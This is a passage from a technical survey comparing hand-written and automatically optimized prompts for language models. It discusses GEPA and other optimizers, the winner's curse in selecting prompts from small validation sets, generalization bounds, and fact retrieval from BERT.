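Searching for a prompt uses labelled examples, whereas a manual prompt can reduce the number needed. In *How Many Data Points is a Prompt Worth?*, Le Scao and Rush (2021) measured this reduction. They fine-tuned RoBERTa-large either with a manual prompt and label words or with a classifier head, a new layer that outputs a class directly and has to learn the task from scratch. They compared the two methods on training sets ranging from 10 examples to the full dataset, repeating the comparison four times at each size, for 1,892 runs in all.

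This gives two curves of accuracy against the number of examples. To compare them, Le Scao and Rush took the range of accuracies that both curves reach, from a_low to a_high, and measured the horizontal distance between the curves at each level:

advantage = 1/(a_high − a_low) × ∫ [n_head(a) − n_prompt(a)] da

Here n_head(a) is the number of examples the classifier head needs to reach accuracy a, and n_prompt(a) is the number the prompted model needs. The integral is the area between the curves, and dividing it by the height of the accuracy range gives the average difference in the number of examples needed.

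Suppose the prompted model reaches 60%, 70% and 80% accuracy with 50, 200 and 600 examples, and the head needs 250, 500 and 1,000 to match it. The distances between them are 200, 300 and 400 examples. Joining the points with straight lines gives an area of 10 × 250 + 10 × 350 = 6,000, and dividing by the 20-point range gives an average advantage of 300 examples for the prompted model.

For the real datasets, the results were:

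| Dataset | Task | Advantage in examples |
|---|---|---|
| MNLI | Inference | 3,506 ± 536 |
| BoolQ | Yes-or-no questions about a passage | 752 ± 46 |
| MultiRC | Questions about a passage | 384 ± 378 |
| COPA | Commonsense reasoning | 288 ± 242 |
| RTE | Inference | 282 ± 34 |
| WSC | Commonsense reasoning | 281 ± 137 |
| CB | Inference | 90 ± 2 |
| WiC | Does a word have the same meaning in two sentences? | −424 ± 74 |

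The prompt hurt performance only on WiC. The estimates for MultiRC and COPA are too uncertain to support firm conclusions. The MNLI figure is large, but MNLI has 392,702 training examples, so the saving matters mainly to someone with only a small part of such a dataset.

These numbers somewhat overstate the benefit of manual prompts, because Le Scao and Rush used the best prompt and the best run at each size. However, they found that the choice of manual prompt usually mattered less than random variation between training runs. They also replaced label words such as "yes" and "no" with random first names. On MNLI this reduced the advantage of prompts by the equivalent of only 150 ± 252 examples, so nearly all of it remained, but on RTE it eliminated the advantage.

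Le Scao and Rush did not test searched or soft prompts, and they leave open whether such prompts would save as many examples as hand-written ones after counting the examples needed to find them. Anyone who can change the model's weights can instead write a prompt by hand and use all the labeled examples for training.

### Optimizers against a set of manual prompts

People who use a commercial model usually don't have that alternative, and the trials on larger models don't change the weights. In *Prompt Selection Matters*, Abraham, Arnal and Marie (2025) tested GPT-3.5 Turbo on seven annotation tasks from the social sciences, such as finding hate speech in tweets or judging the political leaning of news articles. For each task they wrote five prompts: a simple one, one with explanations, one with both explanations and examples, one that asked the model to play a political analyst, and one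 that asked it to reason before answering.

Their optimizer had a language model reword the current prompts, used each version to label the same 400 human-labelled texts, and kept the best two to produce the next set of eight. After 15 rounds, they tested the best prompt on the remaining texts.

The optimized prompt beat all five manual prompts on four of the seven tasks, but on three of those four its 95% confidence interval overlapped with that of the best manual prompt. The intervals did not overlap on political leaning, where the optimized prompt scored 55.4% and the best manual prompt 52.8%. On offensive tweets, the optimized prompt scored 75.0%, compared with 80.6% for the best manual prompt, though only 460 tweets remained for testing the optimized prompt.

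Averaging the scores over all seven tasks shows how far the verdict depends on which manual prompt one picks:

| Prompt | Average score |
|---|---|
| The simple prompt on every task | 65.8 |
| The prompt with explanations on every task | 68.5 |
| The optimized prompt for each task | 69.5 |
| The best manual prompt for each task, chosen with hindsight | 70.2 |

The optimizer improved on the simple prompt in every task, by 3.7 points on average. The last row is unfair to the optimizer, because nobody knows in advance which manual prompt will do best. But the optimizer had 400 labelled texts, and a researcher could have used the same texts to choose among the five manual prompts. That would have taken 2,000 model calls, compared with up to 48,000 for the search, and would probably have given a similar average. Abraham and colleagues are right that the optimizer gives consistently good results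 without anyone having to think of alternative prompts, but their data give little reason to expect it to do better than a careful choice among a few manual prompts.

In *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Eccentric Automatic Prompts*, Battle and Gollapudi (2024) tested hand-written prompts more systematically. They combined five openings, three task descriptions and four endings into 60 system messages, which are standing instructions placed before the question. The openings included "You are an expert mathematician." and the endings included "This will be fun!" They tested the messages on three open models with up to 100 questions from GSM8K, a set of math word problems. They then had each model write its own prompts through a DSPy optimizer, using a separate set of questions.

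Battle and Gollapudi conclude that the optimizer did better, because its prompts had the higher average over the two question sets in 8 of 12 comparisons, with two ties. The average is misleading. The optimizer had chosen its prompt on one set, and the authors seem to have chosen the best of the 60 manual messages on the other. Each side won on its own questions: the optimizer led on its set in all 12 comparisons, and the manual messages led on theirs in 11 and tied in one. With 100 questions in each set, the percentages of correct answers were:

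| Model | Best manual, manual set | Best manual, optimizer's set | Optimized, optimizer's set | Optimized, manual set | Average of all 60 manual, manual set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 43 | 23 | 43 | 39 | 40 |
| Llama 2 13B | 47 | 25 | 40 | 46 | 45 |
| Llama 2 70B | 70 | 39 | 61 | 60 | 66 |

The best manual messages lost 20 to 31 points on the optimizer's questions, while the optimized prompts held steady on the manual set. Battle and Gollapudi take this to mean that optimized prompts generalize better. Luck in picking the best of 60 messages cannot explain such a large drop, because the standard deviation of the 60 scores was less than 2 points for each model. But the optimizer's questions may have been harder, or the two set-ups may have differed in some other way.

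The last two columns avoid the problem, because nobody used those questions to select either the optimized prompt or the average manual message. They show no advantage for the optimizer. On 100 questions a score can easily be off by 5 points, so a small advantage could have gone unnoticed.

Llama 2 70B used the 50-question set to write itself an optimized prompt that Battle and Gollapudi found so strange they would have expected it to fail. On new questions, the model scored 52% with this prompt and 60% without any system message.

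### GEPA's reported scores

GEPA's results strengthened the case for optimizers. Agrawal and colleagues tested it on six tasks: HotpotQA, the fact-checking task HoVer, the privacy task PUPA, IFBench (following precise instructions about the form of an answer) and two sets of mathematics problems. On GPT-4.1 mini, GEPA raised the average score from 53.0 to 65.2, while MIPROv2 reached 58.7 and TextGrad 59.1. On Qwen3 8B, a small open model, GEPA raised the average from 45.2 to 54.9, while MIPROv2 reached 47.8.

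Agrawal and colleagues report in their abstract that GEPA beats MIPROv2 by more than 10%, which matches its largest leads on single tasks. Averaged over all six tasks, GEPA leads by 6.6 points on GPT-4.1 mini and 7.0 on Qwen3 8B. Its gains over the seed prompt are also uneven. On GPT-4.1 mini, about two fifths of the average improvement comes from HotpotQA, where the score rose from 38 to 69.

GEPA outperformed GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that changes the model's weights, by 5.9 points on the six-task average for Qwen3 8B. GEPA used an average of 3,936 runs of the system per task, while GRPO used 24,000. GEPA lost only on AIME-2025, where it scored 32% to GRPO's 38%, a difference of about two correct answers on a set of 30 competition problems.

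GEPA led despite a smaller budget, but it received written feedback on what had gone wrong, while GRPO received only a score. GRPO also improved surprisingly little on some tasks. On HotpotQA it rose from 42.3 to 43.3, while GEPA reached 62.3. The main GRPO runs used LoRA, which trains only a small set of added weights, but Agrawal and colleagues report a similar result when they trained all the model's weights.

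The baseline was a set of short seed prompts that nobody had engineered. The results are good evidence that GEPA beats other optimizers from the same starting point, but they do not show whether it beats a prompt that someone has tried to write well.

### Generating and selecting without reflection

In an audit of such gains, Chen ran APE's plain loop against GEPA and MIPROv2 on the same six tasks, using the original software and default settings for the two optimizers. The six-task averages from the original study and from the audit were:

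| Method | GPT-4.1 mini, original | GPT-4.1 mini, audit | Qwen3 8B, original | Qwen3 8B, audit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seed prompt | 53.03 | 50.20 | 45.23 | 51.08 |
| MIPROv2 | 58.67 | 56.85 | 47.84 | 57.57 |
| GEPA | 65.22 | 61.14 | 54.85 | 62.46 |
| Plain loop | – | 61.14 | – | 62.05 |

GEPA still beat the seed prompt by about 11 points on each model, but its lead over MIPROv2 shrank to between 4 and 5 points. The plain loop tied with GEPA on GPT-4.1 mini and was 0.4 points behind on Qwen3 8B. It averaged 1,761 runs per task, compared with GEPA's 3,936.

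GEPA and the plain loop tied overall on GPT-4.1 mini because their leads on different benchmarks happened to cancel out. GEPA led by 6.0 points on HotpotQA and 4.7 on LiveBench-Math, one of the two mathematics sets. The plain loop led by 5.0 on HoVer, 4.0 on PUPA and 1.7 on IFBench, and the two scored the same on AIME-2025. Each score comes from a single optimization run, so another run could have broken the tie in either direction.

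The tie also depends on a decision about HoVer. The plain loop first scored 45.7 there with 620 runs. Chen openly states that he judged this budget too small, extended it to 7,068 runs, about as many as GEPA had, and reported the new score of 54.7 in the main results. With the original HoVer run, the loop would have averaged 59.6, 1.5 points behind GEPA, with an average budget of only about 690 runs. That is still 86% of GEPA's improvement with less than a fifth of the runs, which seems to me at least as striking as the tie.

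Chen's other experiment is a cleaner test of a single component. StablePrompt, an optimizer, uses reinforcement learning to train the model that writes its prompts. Chen switched off the training, left everything else in place and averaged the results over three seeds. On GLUE and similar classification tasks, the frozen model scored 77.1 and the trained one 76.7. Training raised the score from 54.1 to 55.9 on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, and from 60.7 to 63.0 on open-ended generation tasks. On a set of tasks that require working out an instruction from examples, the frozen model trailed by 4.4 points after 30 rounds, but after 100 rounds it matched the trained model's 30-round score.

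The audit also shows why prompts should be judged only by their scores on new questions. On IFBench with GPT-4.1 mini, the plain loop's chosen prompt scored 96.7 on the validation sample and 51.5 on the test set. Chen attributes such gaps to small validation samples and to choosing prompts that scored well by luck. Luck alone is unlikely to produce a 45-point gap, so the validation requests were probably also easier.

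### A trial in which the seed prompt won

In contrast, *MAGE* (Singh, 2026) reports that GEPA lowered accuracy. On 50 arithmetic problems, GPT-4o mini averaged 62.4% over five seeds with the seed prompt and 34.0% with the prompts that GEPA produced from 30 training problems. MAGE, Singh's extension of GEPA, reached 46.4%, also below the seed prompt. An unoptimized prompt that told the model how to work through the arithmetic scored 70.0%.

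Singh attributes the result to overfitting, since with 30 training problems, a few similar failures can push the prompt towards a narrow strategy. The training scores do not fit this explanation well. In the only run with published training scores, GEPA's prompt rose from 33.3% to 40.0% on the training problems. An overfitted prompt should do well on the problems that shaped it, but 40.0% is close to the 34.0% average on new ones. Oddly, the seed prompt scored 33.3% in training and 62.4% in testing. Either the training problems were much harder or the two scores came from different procedures. Elsewhere in the paper, Singh gives the seed's accuracy as about 33%.

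Singh also wrote the version of GEPA used in the trial, which ran three rounds with three candidates per round. The original GEPA can return the seed prompt, so it should seldom end with a prompt that is 28 points worse. On a second set of 50 logic problems, GEPA and the seed both scored 79.2%. The trial is weak evidence that GEPA makes prompts worse, but it shows that a good fixed prompt can be hard to beat with 30 examples. MIPROv2 started from a prompt that asked for step-by-step reasoning, and its score fell from 71.1% to 68.9%, or about one question in 50.

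### Optimizers against engineered prompts

A few 2026 trials include a hand-written prompt that someone had worked to improve. In *Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps* (2026), a DeepSeek model answered 250 problems from MATH-500, a mathematics benchmark. It got 213 right with the baseline prompt, 218 after manual prompt engineering and 227 with GEPA's prompt. The improvement over the baseline was statistically significant for GEPA (p = 0.0047) but not for manual engineering (p = 0.31). These results don't establish that the nine-problem difference between GEPA and the manual prompt is significant, and GEPA ran only once.

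*Reinforced Agent* (2026) describes a system in which one model reviews another's calls to external tools. GEPA started from a hand-written prompt for the reviewer and raised accuracy from 91.0% to 92.5% in one category of test cases and from 87.6% to 90.4% in another. The prompt grew from 358 to 1,599 tokens.

These gains are smaller than the 12 points that GEPA added to one-line seeds on GPT-4.1 mini, but there was less room for improvement. They amount to 17% and 23% of the initial errors, compared with 26% for the six-task average. *Is It Time To Treat Prompts As Code?* (Lemos, Alves and Ferraz, 2025) likewise reports a gain of 17.8 points from an initial accuracy of 46.2%, and 5.0 points from 85.0%.

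Optimizers can't always repair a poor starting prompt. *Automatically Evolving Prompt Guidelines for Task-Specific Optimization* (2026) reports that existing optimizers could hardly recover the performance lost relative to well-specified prompts, but users who followed guidelines for writing the prompt did recover it. If a prompt leaves out what the user wants, rewording it may not supply the missing information.

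### Why early and recent trials disagree

Differences in the manual prompts explain part of the change. Zhou and colleagues used the best of several candidates, and the strongest prompts in Logan and colleagues' experiments came from earlier papers, where they may have been tuned. GEPA's large gains were measured against short seed prompts. An optimizer has less room to improve on the best of several candidates, as the annotation trial shows.

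The optimizers have changed as well. AutoPrompt had no wording to start from and, in these trials, often only a few dozen examples. A language model that drafts instructions starts with sensible wording and a good deal of information about the task. This explains much of the success of Chen's plain loop, which doesn't use earlier drafts to improve later ones.

Most of the early trials also trained the model's weights, which makes the prompt's wording matter less. This cannot fully explain the results, because AutoPrompt and prompt tuning were also less accurate than manual prompts on RoBERTa with frozen weights when they had only 16 examples per class.

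The type of task may matter most. A prompt for sentiment classification needs little more than the names of the classes, while a prompt for HotpotQA can include instructions on how to search for a missing document, what to leave out of the query and which mistakes to avoid. The annotation trial helps to separate the effect of task type from the other differences between early and recent trials. Like recent trials, it used a frozen commercial model and had a language model write the prompts, but its tasks were simple classification, as in the early trials. Its optimized prompts were about as accurate as well-chosen manual ones. By contrast, GEPA's largest gain on GPT-4.1 mini, 31 points, was on HotpotQA.

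Neither Agrawal and colleagues nor Chen gave a person the optimizer's training examples, transcripts and feedback to write from, so they compared several pages of optimized instructions with a short prompt that served only as a starting point.

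## Choosing a prompt from few examples: selection experiments and theory

A prompt's validation score is a fair estimate of its accuracy only if the score wasn't used to choose the prompt. Each score depends partly on the prompt's real accuracy and partly on which examples happen to be in the validation set. Choosing the highest score favours prompts that those examples happen to suit, so the winning score is too high on average. Statisticians call this the winner's curse. It affects a person comparing five hand-written prompts as well as a program comparing hundreds. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) points out that it occurs even without training the model.

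### How large the inflation is

Suppose ten prompts all have a true accuracy of 70%, and someone tests them on 24 examples. The standard error of each score, its typical distance from 70%, is

√(0.7 × 0.3 / 24) ≈ 0.094, or 9.4 points

If ten prompts all have a true accuracy of 70% and each measured score has a standard error of about 9 points, the top-scoring prompt will score about 84% on average, although it is no better than the other nine. This 14-point inflation arises because the highest of ten independent draws from a normal distribution is, on average, 1.54 standard deviations above the mean. With 500 examples, the standard error is 2 points and the inflation about 3.

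This calculation assumes that the ten scores are independent. In practice, all the prompts are tested on the same examples, and an example that is hard under one prompt is usually hard under the others. Luck in how hard the sampled examples are shifts all the scores together and doesn't affect which prompt scores highest. If the scores have a correlation of 0.5, the inflation with 24 examples falls to about 10 points, and it would be zero if all ten prompts produced identical answers.

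Real candidates also differ in quality, so part of the winner's lead is genuine. Hu and Tang (2026) calculate how much in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*. Suppose the candidates' true accuracies have a standard deviation of s, and the errors in their scores have a standard deviation of e, excluding any error that all candidates share. On average, the best of K candidates then scores κ√(s² + e²) above the average candidate, where κ is the expected maximum of K standard normal draws (1.03 for four candidates). Only a fraction s²/(s² + e²) of that lead is real. If s is 3 points and e is 6, the best of four leads by 6.9 points, of which 1.4 are real. In Hu and Tang's data, between 1% and 51% of the winner's lead was real with 16 examples, depending on the model and task.

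Many optimizers keep a rewrite only if it outscores the current prompt, which adds a further bias when most rewrites are harmful. Suppose a rewrite is truly 5 points worse and the comparison has a standard error of 5 points. The rewrite will look better about one time in six. In those cases, the measured difference is too high by 7.6 points on average, so the optimizer records an average gain of 2.6 points for a change that actually makes the prompt 5 points worse.

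### Inflation in prompt optimizers

Hu and Tang had small Qwen models rewrite their own instructions for 20 rounds. Each round produced four rewrites, and the program kept the best one if it beat the current instruction. The tasks were TREC (sorting questions by the type of answer they need), Banking77 (sorting bank customers' queries) and GSM8K (math problems). Hu and Tang wrote down their hypotheses before the main runs and measured real accuracy on 600 examples not used for selection. With 16 selection examples, the final instruction's score on those examples was 13 to 20 points above its real accuracy. The gap was 1 to 5 points with 256 examples.

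A larger selection set didn't always lead to a better prompt. On TREC, the smaller model's real gain rose from 13.7 points with 16 examples to 24.2 with 256, but on GSM8K no setting gained more than 3.1 points. On Banking77, the runs with 16 examples had an average reported gain of 12.5 points but ended 0.6 points below the seed instruction.

They found the same inflation in GEPA. With 16 validation examples and a budget of 1,000 scored answers, its gains over the seed were:

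| Task | Gain on the 16 validation examples | Gain on 600 new examples |
|---|---|---|
| TREC | 38.8 | 19.2 |
| Banking77 | 18.8 | 1.2 |
| GSM8K | 6.2 | −0.9 |

With 256 validation examples, the two measures differed by at most 3 points. GEPA's real gains hardly depended on the size of the validation set, probably because scoring each candidate on a small set takes fewer answers and leaves more of the budget for search. With 2,250 scored answers, GEPA built a pool of 91 candidates with 16 examples and only 9 with 256, and its real gains on TREC were 18.5 and 19.0 points respectively. MIPROv2, which chose from much the same instructions in both cases, did benefit from more examples, gaining 5.8 points on TREC with 16 and 11.4 with 256.

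The score an optimizer displays at the end of a run is therefore a poor guide to how much the prompt has improved. This does not undermine the published GEPA results, which come from separate test sets.

*Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps* shows how to check whether a validation gain could be due to luck. In a GEPA run on HotpotQA with 100 validation examples, the best of nine candidates gained 1.3 points. Luck alone would typically have produced a gain of 2.6 points, so the result is no evidence of improvement. On MATH-500, the selected prompt gained 6.0 points, and luck alone would have produced a gain above 4.9 points only 5% of the time. That prompt also did better on the test set.

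A small set of examples can also hide a real difference between prompts. In *More Debate, Same Evidence* (2026), two prompts for checking whether evidence supports a claim each got 16 of 24 examples right. On 120 new examples, one got ten more right than the other.

The simplest remedy is to set some examples aside. Hu and Tang scored only the first and last instructions on 64 unused examples. This removed the average bias in the reported gain and cut its typical error from 15.5 points to 5.7, which is still as large as many real gains. Stricter rules for accepting a rewrite did not improve the final prompts.

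Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, propose SIREN, a method for estimating how well a whole procedure of tuning and selection performs on new data. It takes a finished shortlist of prompts and a fresh pool of examples, splits the pool in two many times, and each time weights the prompts by their scores on one part and evaluates the weighted mixture on the other. In the main experiments, a prompt that scores 80% gets only about 10% more weight than one that scores 70%, so the estimate will usually be close to the shortlist's average accuracy and may be well below the accuracy of the prompt someone would actually use.

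Ordinary cross-validation adds little when the model is frozen and the prompt is fixed. The model gives the same answers however the examples are divided, so averaging over the divisions reproduces the original score. Cross-validation is more informative when some of the examples are part of the prompt.

### Choosing a prompt with five examples

In *True Few-Shot Learning with Language Models*, Perez, Kiela and Cho (2021) tested prompt selection with five labelled facts for each of the 41 relations in LAMA. They used nine models, from an 82-million-parameter version of GPT-2 to the largest GPT-3. Each relation had about twelve candidate prompts, taken from LAMA's manual prompts and the mined and paraphrased ones that Jiang and colleagues had collected. The models' weights stayed frozen, and the labelled facts appeared in the prompt as solved examples.

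They compared two ways of choosing. Cross-validation puts four of the facts in the prompt, measures the log loss on the fifth, and averages over all five choices of the fact left out:

CV = (1/5) × Σ −log p(yᵢ | xᵢ, the other four facts)

Description length goes through the facts in order and measures the loss on each one given only the facts before it:

MDL = (1/5) × Σ −log p(yᵢ | xᵢ, facts 1 to i − 1)

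The name comes from data compression. The summed losses give the length of the shortest message that would convey the five answers to someone who has the same model and learns from each answer as it arrives. A prompt that makes the answers more predictable allows a shorter message. Perez and colleagues averaged both measures over all 120 orderings of the five facts, then picked the prompt with the lowest average.

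The chosen prompts were 5 to 7 points less accurate than the best available ones and closed only 20 to 40% of the gap between the average prompt and the best. For the largest GPT-3 model, cross-validation found the best prompt 21% of the time, compared with 9% for a random pick.

Selection was also unreliable. On most of the models, cross-validation beat the average prompt only about 56% of the time, and about 27% of the time it lost roughly 13 points. On the largest GPT-3, it lost 40 points about one time in twenty. More computation did not help, and neither did raising the number of examples to 40 on models with up to 6.7 billion parameters. Results were similar on three classification tasks with only three or four manual prompts each.

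The shortfall of 5 to 7 points is probably somewhat too large, because Perez and colleagues seem to have picked the best prompt by its accuracy on the same 120 test facts they used to report it. The winner's curse therefore inflates that figure as well. It doesn't affect the comparison with the average prompt, which is the more worrying result for someone who has only five examples.

Schick and Schütze (2021) replied in *True Few-Shot Learning with Prompts* that there is no need to choose a single prompt. Their method, PET, fine-tunes a model with several manual prompts and combines the results. Without a validation set, it came close to non-expert humans on 7 of the 11 tasks in RAFT, a benchmark drawn from practical applications. This shows that manual prompts can work well with few labels, but because PET updates the model's weights, it offers no way to pick a single prompt for a frozen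 model.

### Hidden examples behind manual prompts

If five or even 40 examples are too few to identify a good prompt, the good manual prompts in earlier papers must have come from intuition, luck or more data. Perez and colleagues found that they often came from more data. The developers of GPT-3 tried different phrasings and numbers of solved examples to raise validation accuracy. The developers of CLIP, a model that matches images with text, reported high "zero-shot" accuracy (accuracy without any labelled examples) on the image collection ImageNet. But their published code shows that they had tuned the prompts and class names on ImageNet's 1.28 million training images. Tuning the prompts alone raised accuracy by about 5 points.

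Validation examples can also make a new method seem like more of an improvement than it is. The fine-tuning method ADAPET scored 77.3 on SuperGLUE, a collection of eight language tasks, compared with 74.1 for PET. Its developers had used validation data to decide when to stop training and how many words to mask. When Perez and colleagues instead made these choices by cross-validation on 32 examples, ADAPET averaged 73.0.

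This changes how to read a comparison between a manual prompt and a searched one. The search uses a stated number of examples, say 16 per class. If the manual prompt's author rejected earlier versions because they scored badly on 1,000 examples, then the manual prompt has used 1,000 examples, even though it appears to use none. The same applies to Le Scao and Rush's finding that a prompt can be worth hundreds of examples, since some of that value may come from the examples used to tune the prompt.

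Perez and colleagues recommend counting every example that influenced any decision, including the choice of wording, and listing all the prompts considered. Few people who write prompts by hand keep such records, so the contribution of uncounted examples usually can't be measured afterwards.

### What theory can guarantee

Learning theory limits how far a prompt's true error can exceed its error on the examples used to choose it. For one prompt fixed in advance, the probability that the difference is more than ε is at most e^(−2nε²), where n is the number of examples. With a set P of candidates, the probability that at least one of them exceeds the limit is at most |P| times as high. Setting |P| × e^(−2nε²) equal to a small risk δ and solving for ε gives

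true error ≤ observed error + √((ln|P| + ln(1/δ)) / 2n)

The bound holds for every prompt in the set at once, so it also holds for the one selected. For ten prompts, 24 examples and a 5% risk, the added term is 0.33. This is much larger than the average inflation of 0.14 in the earlier example, because the bound has to hold in 95% of cases and for prompts of any accuracy.

The set P must contain every prompt that could have been chosen, including those that nobody tested. An optimizer that reads the examples fits its candidates to them, so counting only the candidates it wrote would understate the risk. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows 50,000¹⁰ ten-token prompts, which makes ln|P| about 108. With 1,000 examples, the added term is √((108 + 3) / 2,000), or about 0.24. For a 500-token prompt, it is about 1.6. An error rate can't exceed 1, so the bound gives no information at that length,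 and GEPA's prompts can be even longer.

The 500-token prompt would need about 49,000 examples to get back to 0.24. *On the Capability and Limitation of Hard Prompt* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) proves upper and lower bounds on the number of examples needed, and both grow roughly in proportion to the prompt's length. Such results limit what can be guaranteed for all prompts of a given length, but a particular long prompt tuned on few examples may still work well.

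The counting argument doesn't apply to soft prompts, because there are infinitely many possible vectors.

### Giving likely prompts a smaller penalty

The bound above treats "Is this review positive?" and a random string of tokens as equally plausible winners. Akinwande, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding prompt engineering may not require rethinking generalization*, instead weight each prompt p by q(p), the probability that a language model gives to its text. This is an application of PAC-Bayes theory, in which one spreads the permitted risk unevenly over the candidates before seeing the data:

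true error ≤ observed error + √((ln(1/q(p)) + ln(n/δ) + 2) / (2n − 1))

If the language model gives each token of a ten-token prompt a typical probability of 1 in 20, ln(1/q(p)) is about 30, compared with 108 under equal weighting. With 1,000 examples, the added term falls from 0.24 to about 0.14. A prompt of random tokens gets no such reduction. A fluent 500-token prompt would have a term of 0.87, which is below 1 but too large to be useful.

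Akinwande and colleagues tested this on image classifiers built from CLIP, searching for the wording of each class description one token at a time. In the table, the equal-weight bound comes from counting all prompts of the same length, and all figures are error rates in percent:

| Dataset | Examples used in the search | New examples | Equal-weight bound | Weighted bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 2.3 | 2.8 | 12.8 | 6.3 |
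| CIFAR-100 | 14.2 | 18.0 | 47.1 | 26.6 |
| OfficeHome | 7.0 | 11.5 | 60.1 | 26.0 |
| CIFAR-10, 20 per class | 2.0 | 13.8 | 167.5 | 63.4 |
| CIFAR-100, 20 per class | 15.6 | 36.7 | 180.1 | 63.7 |

With plenty of data, the weighted bound is close enough to the real error to be informative. When Akinwande and colleagues gave some training images random labels, accuracy on the training images fell too, which suggests that short prompts have little capacity to memorize noise. But with 20 images per class, the prompts overfit by 12 points on CIFAR-10 and 21 on CIFAR-100.

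A method can have an error bound above 100% without overfitting. A simple classifier trained on CLIP's image features with the same 20 images per class had a bound of 259% on CIFAR-10 and a real error of 3.8%, lower than the searched prompt's 13.8%.

In October 2025, Madras, Safyan and Zhang (2025), in *Prompts Generalize with Low Data*, extended the approach to small datasets. They set aside m of the n examples to write a "prior prompt", a text that the language model reads before it judges how likely a task prompt is. After reading about hate speech, for instance, the model finds a question about hate speech much less surprising. They prove that, for error rates, the average gap between true and observed error is at most

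√(average of ln(1/q(p | prior prompt)) / 2(n − m))

Using more examples for the prior prompt may make the final prompt more probable, but it leaves fewer examples in the denominator.

In their experiment, Madras and colleagues had Gemini 2.0 Flash classify online comments as hate speech or not. They ran ProTeGi with a version of the bound as its objective, so the search favoured prompts that were both accurate and probable. The best bound, obtained with a short hand-written prior prompt, was 0.468 for the prompt "Is this hate speech?", which had a test error of 0.112. The theorem's new element, a prior prompt derived from data, gave a looser bound of 0.695.

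With the published inputs (an observed error of 0.131, a log probability of −17.4, 160 examples and a 10% risk), the formula printed in the paper gives 0.61 rather than the published 0.468. It gives 0.468 only if one drops a factor of 2 from the last term. The result still holds, because directly solving the inequality behind the formula gives a lower value, about 0.37.

A search for accuracy alone produced a much longer prompt, with an error of 8.7% on the search examples and 14.1% on new ones. The prompt "Is this hate speech?" had an error of 13.1% on the search examples and 11.2% on new ones. These results are consistent with the idea that favouring probable prompts reduces overfitting, but the confidence intervals for the errors on new examples overlap.

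### Gaps measured on new examples

Measured gaps are usually much smaller than the bounds allow. In *Beyond Aggregate Accuracy*, Mitra and Mahmud (2026) had GPT-5 revise prompts for GPT-4o mini and GPT-4.1 mini over up to three rounds. The tasks covered hearsay law, six subjects from MMLU, IFBench, competition mathematics and the privacy task PUPA. Across the 17 runs that ended with an edited prompt, accuracy rose by an average of 7.9 points on the validation examples and 5.2 on the test examples, so about two thirds of the gain carried over. In three of the 12 runs where validation accuracy improved, test accuracy fell by one question each.

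Picking the best-scoring round doesn't seem to explain this gap, because the gap also appears in the eight of 17 runs that returned the last round's prompt. According to the published results, those eight gained 7.8 points on validation and 3.4 on the test. The nine that returned the round with the best validation score gained 8.0 and 6.7. The groups covered different tasks and the sets were small, so the difference between them means little. A possible cause of the gap is that GPT-5 saw the validation questions whose answers had changed after its previous edit, and could write instructions to suit them.

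That effect was large in a separate experiment. An earlier version of the optimizer raised accuracy on 64 hearsay questions from 68.8% to 73.4% without seeing them, and to 95.3% when it used the same questions as feedback.

Mitra and Mahmud also counted how many test questions each new prompt fixed and how many it broke:

| Task and model | Test questions | Fixed | Broken | Net change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
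| Hearsay, GPT-4o mini | 49 | 8 | 9 | −1 |
| Hearsay, GPT-4.1 mini | 49 | 7 | 6 | +1 |
| IFBench, GPT-4.1 mini | 42 | 12 | 2 | +10 |
| PUPA, GPT-4.1 mini | 38 | 10 | 0 | +10 |

These counts help readers judge whether a net change is more than luck. If each changed answer is equally likely to be a fix or a break, 17 changes will typically produce a net difference of about 4, so the first row is no evidence that the new prompt is worse. Twelve fixes and two breaks would be unlikely by chance. The counts also matter to anyone replacing a working prompt, because a new prompt with the same accuracy may fail on questions the old one got right. Some changes are variation between runs, but probably not many, since only one outcome changed when Mitra and Mahmud ran the same prompt twice on 42 IFBench questions.

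Lumer, Sen and colleagues (2026), in *Reflective Prompt Optimization of a Deep-Research Agent*, used a much larger test set. Their system searches a collection of documents and writes a report with citations, which is scored from 0 to 1 on the correctness of the answer and the quality of the citations. GEPA tuned the system's two prompts on 24 training tasks and used 24 validation tasks to choose among seven versions. The validation score rose from 0.672 to 0.874. On 500 new tasks about other topics, the score rose from 0.702 to 0.781 (95% confidence interval for the gain 0.051 to 0.107), which is about two fifths of the gain on the validation tasks.

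The two winning prompts contained lists of training questions with their answers, but this memorization didn't help much. The lists made up 52% of one prompt and 39% of the other, yet the score on those same 24 questions rose by only 0.090, about as much as on new topics.

Lumer and colleagues instead attribute the gap to selection on a small set with noisy graders, and their numbers are consistent with this. The variation between tasks implies a standard error of about 0.065 for an average gain over 24 tasks. The validation gain exceeded the test gain by 0.123, which is not surprising for the best of several candidates. In two repeat runs the gap was 0.160 and 0.034, while the test gains were 0.130 and 0.112. The real improvement was thus fairly stable, even though the validation score exaggerated it by very different amounts. In MAGE, tuning on 30 problems seemed to make the prompt worse,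 but that is not the usual outcome.

The kind of feedback also affected how much of the improvement carried over to new tasks. The gain on 120 new tasks averaged 0.075 over two runs with separate comments on each aspect of the citations, but −0.021 with a single overall score.

Lumer and colleagues also tested what they call a hand-written recipe, which they made by deleting the memorized answers from GEPA's optimized prompt. This left rules such as giving the answer first and attaching one citation to each claim. A person could have written these rules, but here the optimizer found them. On 100 new tasks, the recipe achieved 57% of the optimized prompt's gain, but with so few tasks, its score did not differ significantly from the seed's or the full optimized prompt's.

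## Fact retrieval with control models: knowledge or learned guesses

If a tuned prompt retrieves more facts from BERT, either BERT already stored those facts or the prompt added information from the facts used to tune it. Testing on new facts does not show which, because answers that are common in the tuning facts, such as "French", are also common in the new ones.

Earlier work had largely assumed that a tuned prompt could not itself supply information that helps predict the test facts, because the tuning and test facts do not overlap. For example, learning that Dante was born in Florence should not help predict where John Donne was born. Zhong and colleagues tested this assumption after their tuned prompts had set a new record on LAMA.

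### The scores and one exception

These are the percentages of facts that BERT-base completed correctly, averaged over relations:

| Prompt | All 41 relations | The two capital-city relations |
|---|---|---|
| Manual | 31.1 | 68.0 |
| LPAQA | 34.1 | 65.0 |
| AutoPrompt | 42.2 | 58.0 |
| OptiPrompt, started from the manual prompt | 48.6 | 59.6 |

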